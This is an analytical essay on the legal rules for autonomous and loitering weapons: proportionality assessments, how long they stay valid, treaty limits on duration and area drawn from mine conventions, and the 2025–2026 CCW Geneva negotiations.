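According to Sari, the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso thinks that doing the proportionality calculation beforehand is legally adequate only when weapons "without loitering capabilities" carry out deliberate missions, which are planned in advance against known targets. Planners of these missions know the place and roughly the time of the strike, so they can estimate who will be there. When a munition searches for hours, they don't know where or when it will strike.

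Amoroso's condition captures the main problem, but loitering may not be the best criterion. The important factors are how many different strikes are possible and how much can change before each one. A crew can get little wrong when its munition circles for five minutes over empty desert. A cruise missile on its way to a chosen building does not loiter, yet its planners' information may be hours old when it arrives.

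Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti take the strictest position. They argue that the law requires attackers to exercise discretion, that automated systems cannot do so, and that autonomous weapons are therefore unlawful. Sari uses this conclusion against the ICRC, but Lieblich and Benvenisti accept it, so his dilemma is not a problem for them.

Their difficulty is government practice. Dozens of countries already use ship and base defences that can fire at incoming missiles without human approval, and few lawyers consider this a crime. But these defences mostly operate under human supervision, with few civilians nearby, so their acceptance doesn't show that governments would accept an unsupervised munition over a city.

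Judging by the limits it proposes, the ICRC would probably reply to Sari that if the crew restricts the type of target, the area and the time tightly enough, only a few strikes are possible and a person can assess all of them before launch. Sari himself describes such limits as the conditions under which an advance assessment "could realistically be made at all".

Suppose a navy sends a weapon to search a patch of sea for 20 minutes, just after a patrol aircraft has checked the whole patch and found two ships, both enemy warships. The launch crew does not know which one the weapon will hit, but either strike would be lawful. It seems pedantic to say that the crew has not finished verifying the target.

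But here the crew has looked at both ships and chosen to attack them as a pair. Under sub-paragraph 1A of the Geneva text, the crew may have determined a specific group of targets, which would take the weapon out of the definition. The ICRC's reply is most convincing for weapons that are barely autonomous.

The case is harder when no aircraft has looked. The crew has checked the area but has not seen any ship. It knows only that merchant ships have been avoiding the area for weeks and that enemy warships sometimes pass through. Sari would say that nobody has verified the particular ship the weapon hits. The ICRC could answer that if only a warship can reasonably be expected to match the profile there, every possible strike is lawful, including the one that occurs.

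The ICRC's reasoning is sound if the crew's knowledge of the area is reliable and recent. The *Milošević* judgment shows the danger of assuming instead that whatever is in a zone must be military. The ICRC and Sari therefore give the same practical advice for an empty sea. They differ over places with civilians, where the ICRC opposes any use of autonomous weapons and Sari would allow one that verifies its targets well enough.

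Sari's permission depends on evidence that armies seldom have. Error rates from a test range may not hold where the war is fought, as Jacques's work on look-alikes showed. Until armies collect error rates there, a commander has little basis for believing that a weapon verifies its targets as well as the law requires, and the ICRC's limits are the safer rule. Better testing could change that, and Sari's view, unlike a flat ban on delegation, allows for this.

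The ICRC's position is also less rigid than Sari's criticism implies. The ICRC does write that the legal assessments "can only be made before the activation", but in the same paper it says that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions by themselves and that weapons should let users monitor the situation and intervene. A supervisor who intervenes at 12:50 has made an assessment after activation. The ICRC's position makes more sense if the crew must be satisfied before launch that every possible strike would be lawful, and a supervisor then watches for anything that proves them wrong.

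On this reading, the ICRC and Sari agree about many actual weapons. Sari accepts that if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the law requires their involvement, unless the delay would destroy the military advantage. The ICRC says that attackers may have to choose a weapon that allows quick intervention over one that does not. On both views, a commander who has a Harpy and a Harop, either of which would work, should probably send the Harop with an operator on the link. The choice is harder if jamming would cut the link.

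### How long the assessment holds

According to Sari, SIPRI left open how far in advance people may make these assessments, how long an assessment stays valid after activation, and whether someone has to keep it up to date. Article 57 does not give a number of hours. The answer depends on what can change and on how sure the attacker has to be, and governments disagree about how sure that is.

The earlier model of ageing can show how much this disagreement matters. Military manuals don't use percentages, so suppose that "reasonable certainty" means 95% and "more likely than not" means just over 50%. Suppose also that the planners are completely sure at launch and that changes occur at a constant rate.

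| What may change | Average time until it does | Assessment holds at 95% | Assessment holds at just over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher leaves after firing | 5 minutes | 15 seconds | 3 minutes 28 seconds |
| Headquarters moves out of a building | 24 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes | 16 hours 38 minutes |
| Headquarters moves, friendly troops arrive or displaced families move in | 24, 48 and 72 hours | 40 minutes | 9 hours |

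With the same information about the same headquarters, the assessment lasts more than 13 times as long if an army asks only whether the headquarters is more likely than not still there than if it wants 95% certainty. A nine-hour flight would be acceptable under the looser standard, but the stricter one would require new information within 75 minutes of launch.

The planners' initial confidence matters even more under the strict standard. If they are 96% sure at launch, the time falls from 1 hour 14 minutes to 15 minutes, and if they are 94% sure, they should not launch.

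How long the launch assessment holds also depends on the type of target. The ICRC distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from objects that become military through their use, location or purpose. A civilian lorry that an army uses to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it serves that purpose. It may return to civilian use the same afternoon with its shape unchanged. This is why the ICRC recommends restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

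When the target is a person, an assessment made at launch can become outdated within seconds, because a soldier who is a lawful target may be wounded or surrender. States also do not agree on a sign of surrender. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France, among others, take a white flag to mean surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. In August 2026 the ICRC again warned the GGE about the danger to wounded, sick or surrendering combatants, and it wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

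A tank usually remains a military objective for much longer than an estimate of civilian harm remains accurate, although its crew may surrender it or friendly troops may capture it. A tank that is alone in a field at 10:00 and moving at 40 kilometres an hour can be in a village 10 kilometres away by 10:15. It still matches the target profile, so the crew that launched the weapon was right about the type of target, but its judgement about civilian harm is now wrong. Restricting a weapon to tanks and radars therefore addresses only the first judgement, while the ICRC's proposal to keep such weapons away from civilians addresses the second.

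## Limits on duration and area in treaties, directives and drafts

A few treaties on mines and some submunitions limit how long a weapon may stay dangerous after people have left it, which Article 57 does not. For autonomous weapons in general, governments have so far discussed only standards that a commander would turn into limits in hours and kilometres for each mission.

### One hour for a drifting mine

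Both navies in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Many drifted away, and they kept sinking Chinese coastal boats after the war. Article 1 of Hague Convention VIII, a 1907 treaty on naval mines, forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them.

The hour starts when control ends, which may be well after the mine enters the water. The convention doesn't define control, so a crew watching its mines through binoculars from five kilometres away could claim that the hour had not begun. An army could make a similar claim about an autonomous weapon whose operator has a stop button but never touches it.

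An hour was enough for a fleeing ship to drop mines in front of a pursuer, and it limited how far the mines could drift. A mine in a 2-knot current drifts less than 4 kilometres in an hour, while a Harpy flying at its average speed covers 120 kilometres.

Article 1 also requires an anchored mine to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed. These rules need no time limit, because an event ends the danger. For anchored mines still in place, Article 3 only asks governments to do their utmost to make them harmless within "a limited time". Navies used such mines to close off harbours for months and wanted to leave them where they were. The drafters therefore kept this limit vague, although they had set a number for mines that nobody needed after an hour.

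### Thirty days and 120 days on land

The Technical Annex to Amended Protocol II (1996) requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than 10% may fail to do so. Each mine must also have a back-up that disables it, such as a battery that runs out permanently. With both features, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

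The same standard covers anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand outside a fenced and guarded area. Mines inside such an area have no time limit, because the fence and guards keep civilians out. Mines that throw fragments in one direction may be used without the fence for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays close and keeps civilians away.

These numerical limits do not apply to anti-vehicle mines. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruct or similar mechanism only where feasible, with a back-up that disables the mine when it no longer serves its military purpose. Mines that soldiers lay by hand have no time limit while the fighting lasts. Under these rules, the roadside mine in the earlier example could have stayed active for three years, rather than only from 1 March until the truck came on 22 March.

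The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions also limits the number of strikes. It bans most munitions that scatter smaller bombs (submunitions), but exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target object, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. One such munition can therefore make at most nine strikes. This is probably the closest any treaty comes to a cap on autonomous engagements.

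### Why governments could agree on these numbers

A mine stays in place or drifts slowly, so a limit on how long it is active also largely determines the area it can affect. A flying weapon needs at least one limit on time and one on area, and even then someone has to check what is in the area.

The 30-day and 120-day figures also describe properties of the device that don't depend on the war, so engineers can test them anywhere. If 29 mines in a row destroy themselves on time, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%. Another 299 successful tests of the back-up would show, with the same confidence, that its failure rate is below 1%. If the two mechanisms fail independently, no more than one mine in a thousand will remain active after both. A loitering munition's error rate, by contrast, depends on where it flies.

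The limits were a fairly small burden on the mines' owners. Old mines obstruct the army that laid them, and American scatterable mines could already destroy themselves after hours or days. Countries that could not comply at once could defer the standard for up to nine years after the protocol took effect. A time limit would be a greater burden on the buyer of a loitering munition, who pays for the hours it can stay in the air.

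The United States, Russia and Israel now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons, but all three joined Amended Protocol II, which limits how long some mines can stay active.

### Limits that a commander sets

The Pentagon's directive sets no fixed time limit. It requires testing to establish that a weapon stays within the timeframe and geographic area its commander intends, and that it stops or seeks operator input if it can't. The tests don't assess whether those limits are sensible, which is left to the commander.

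"Timeframe" could mean a window, such as 10:00 to 12:00, in which every strike must fall, or it could mean the length of a single engagement. CNAS counts an engagement from detection, so under the second reading a munition that searched for six hours and then dived within a minute would have used only that minute of its timeframe. The window reading is more plausible because the directive pairs the timeframe with a geographic area.

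The directive is also an internal order. The Pentagon can rewrite it, and other governments have no right to enforce it.

### The Geneva limits, clause by clause

The December 2025 rolling text from the GGE on LAWS lists limits as ways for states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the group's phrase for enough human involvement in the circumstances. It uses "should" for all of them:

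- States should ensure that the people responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements it can carry out autonomously.
- The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention.
- It should be possible to deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" the weapon should have a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it.
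- States should keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The deactivation clause uses the vocabulary of the mine rules but omits their numbers. Because of the "and/or", a weapon with no radio link can comply by destroying itself. A munition that crashes in a chosen spot after nine hours might well satisfy the clause.

The Chair's next version, dated 5 June 2026, was included unchanged in the draft report of 7 July, according to a United Nations transcript. Paragraph 36 of that draft had four measures, down from five in the December text. The missing one was probably the perimeter clause, because the ICRC objected in its August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the restriction to military objectives by nature had disappeared, and in December that restriction was in the same sub-paragraph as the perimeter.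 Losing the perimeter matters less because another clause still covered geographical scope.

The wording in the December text was "military objects", without "by nature". A civilian lorry carrying soldiers might have counted as one, so the clause was weaker than the ICRC described.

On 3 September the Chair circulated a revised draft. He described one measure, probably the clause on duration and area, as essentially in line with the group's 2023 report, with clarifications to make it operational. The United Nations transcript is missing some sub-paragraph letters, so this identification rests on the measure's position. The 2023 report had asked states to limit target types and the duration, geographical scope and scale of operations "when necessary", which leaves each government to judge whether limits are needed.

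The limits on duration and area seem to have survived the last changes to the group's report, which was adopted by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September, at a meeting that ran into the early hours of Saturday. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what those changes removed, and the limits are not on the list. The Chair later told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that the report specifies how people exercise control and judgement.

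| Limit | December 2025 | July 2026 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target types, duration, area, number of engagements | Included | Kept | Apparently kept, close to the 2023 wording |
| Changes to mission parameters by the system | No "significant" change without a human | Kept | Kept, with "material" as the likely threshold |
| Deactivation or self-destruction | Included | Kept | Apparently kept |
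| Defined perimeter | Included | Apparently dropped | Apparently absent |
| Military objects only | Included | Dropped | Apparently not restored |
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Included | Kept | Kept |
| Predictability and reliability | Absent | Included | Dropped |

The threshold for changes to mission parameters had been controversial since January, when, as Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, observers at an online consultation worried about the word "significantly". In September the Chair chose "material", saying that words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. The new word does not seem clearer. Suppose a munition has a square search area 3 kilometres across, and its software shifts the square by 200 metres every ten minutes to follow a vehicle. Each shift replaces only 7% of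 the ground, which hardly seems material. After 15 shifts, or two and a half hours, the square contains none of the ground that the crew authorised. The clause works only if one measures the change from the area that a person last approved.

Setting wide parameters is another way around the clause. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye said the clause does not preclude autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorised, including for self-protection and navigation. If the crew authorises everything within 200 kilometres, the software can move its search anywhere in that circle without changing a parameter. The clause on geographical scope is supposed to prevent such settings, but it sets no numerical limit.

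Türkiye also recorded its understanding of the paragraphs that use "must". Its examples do not include paragraph 36, so the limits are probably still things that states "should" do. The examples do include the ban in paragraph 32 on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, but Türkiye regards that ban as restating duties that states already have.

The December draft required states to take the limits into account when designing, developing and using a weapon. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report does not mention design and development. This more general deletion probably matters most for duration. The mine rules constrain manufacturers, because a mine without the required mechanism is unlawful however carefully an army lays it. The September limits seem to apply only to use, so a manufacturer can build a drone with no maximum search time and leave the setting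 to the customer.

### Who should set the limits

The main camps disagree about who should limit duration and area, and hardly anyone has proposed a numerical limit. The ICRC urged states to keep the measures in paragraph 36 at their "current level of detail". It also wanted to add the rule restricting targets to military objectives by nature and a ban on weapons that target people.

Campaign groups have concentrated on making rules legally binding. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others, as Human Rights Watch (2026) reported a few days before the Review Conference. Limits on time and area would apply to the regulated weapons. Their statement does not propose specific limits in hours or kilometres.

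Treaty supporters defended the draft's wording against further cuts. By September, 76 states backed negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and that another mandate only to discuss would not resolve the remaining disputes. In March, as Varella reports, Pakistan argued that states should ask whether safeguards can meet this century's challenges, rather than whether the words already appear in humanitarian law. Supporters of a numerical cap would need this argument, because humanitarian law contains no general numerical cap.

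Russia rejects any additional limits. According to the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting, it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said that states should decide on the forms and methods of human control themselves. Under that approach, each army would decide how long its weapons may search.

Pentagon policy already requires limits on time and area, and the United States objects mainly to the heading above the Geneva limits. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the US argument that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" is a new term that humanitarian law does not require and that states interpret differently. Drafters could try attaching the limits to the ban in paragraph 32 instead. That ban already refers to what humanitarian law requires, and limiting a weapon's time and area is an obvious way to limit its effects.

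### Two more years

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on the 21st. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single party can block a proposal.

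A News reports that the compromise gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. This goes further than the old mandate, which asked only for "elements of an instrument". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one, and pointed out that in a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had called for negotiations.

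Delegates may not know what they are agreeing to when they discuss a limit, because its legal force is undecided. A government might accept a 24-hour cap in a voluntary code but refuse it in a treaty. The vague wording of paragraph 36 would be easier to include in either, which gives negotiators a reason to keep it.

### A cap or a standard for two weapons

Two hypothetical weapons show what effect a numerical limit on duration or area could have. The first is a small drone with a 30-minute battery, which an army sends over a town to find military trucks. It flies at 60 kilometres an hour and scans a strip 200 metres wide, so it covers 6 square kilometres. The second is an underwater vehicle that waits in the open sea for 30 days and torpedoes warships of a certain type. It detects ships by sound up to 2 kilometres away on either side.

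Suppose the town has 50 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, the sea has one merchant ship per 1,000 square kilometres, and merchant ships sail at 15 knots. Suppose also that both weapons mistake one civilian object in a thousand for a target, and that no real targets are present. The drone passes 300 vehicles in half an hour and has a 26% chance of at least one false match. The underwater vehicle detects about 80 merchant ships in a month and has an 8% chance.

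A one-hour cap on every autonomous weapon would make the underwater vehicle useless without restricting the drone, which is the more dangerous of the two in this comparison. A 30-day cap would allow both. An area cap would do little to limit an underwater vehicle that hardly moves. The vehicle monitors by sound a circle of less than 13 square kilometres, so it would meet a fairly strict area limit even if a month of shipping passed through that circle.

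A case-by-case standard can treat the two weapons differently. A commander who has to anticipate the drone's effects should keep it out of the town, while one who knows the shipping lanes could reasonably allow the underwater vehicle a long patrol. But the person applying the standard usually wants the mission to go ahead, and after a wrong strike the army and its critics could disagree about what counted as adequate. A fixed limit of seven days would leave much less room for dispute if the strike came on the eighth.

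The standard also works poorly when circumstances change after a commander reasonably decides to launch. Suppose that on day ten merchant ships reroute around a war zone and traffic near the underwater vehicle rises fivefold. Its chance of a false match over the whole patrol rises from 8% to 25%, about the same as the drone's, although the weapon has not changed.

A cap on the time since a person last reviewed the mission would fit this case better than a cap on the whole patrol. Suppose the underwater vehicle must hold fire unless staff renew its permission every 24 hours using current shipping reports. They would withdraw permission by day 11 at the latest, and the chance of a false match would be at most 4%. With renewal every three days, that figure would rise to 6%, but the vehicle would need only 9 contacts in the month instead of 29. A navy worried about exposing its vehicle near the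 surface could therefore accept the longer interval and keep most of the benefit.

This resembles the Hague rule, under which a one-hour limit starts when control ends, except that renewal would require someone to look at new information. A vehicle that misses its renewal can also keep listening without firing, so the owner doesn't lose it.

Requiring renewal would not constrain the drone, because its battery would die long before any plausible deadline. A rule about towns could. Protocol III of the CCW, on incendiary weapons, forbids attacks with air-delivered incendiaries on military objectives inside a "concentration of civilians", which includes inhabited towns and villages and columns of refugees. A similar rule would stop the drone without setting a limit in square kilometres. The United States joined Protocol III but reserved the right to make such attacks where it judged that they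 would cause less harm to civilians than other weapons. It would probably argue the same for a precise autonomous drone, and sometimes it might be right, since the alternative could be artillery.

A cap on autonomous weapons could apply in addition to the duty to anticipate their effects. Amended Protocol II takes this approach to mines by applying its general rules against indiscriminate use to all of them, including those that destroy themselves on time. Otherwise, a commander with a 24-hour limit might treat it as permission and never ask whether two hours would be enough.

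Negotiators could start with limits that existing weapons already meet, as the mine rules partly did. A 12-hour limit on airborne weapons that search for targets without contact with an operator would not affect the Harpy, which stays up for about nine hours, but it would rule out future solar-powered drones that search this way for days. Governments planning weapons that search for longer than 12 hours would object.

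Checking compliance with a time limit would be harder than it is with mines. An inspector can take a mine apart and find the timer, but a drone's time limit is usually a software setting that its owner can change the night before an attack. To enforce a cap, investigators would need a record from the weapon of when it launched, when a person last renewed its permission and when it struck. The July draft required the weapon's functioning to be traceable, but the September report dropped that word.
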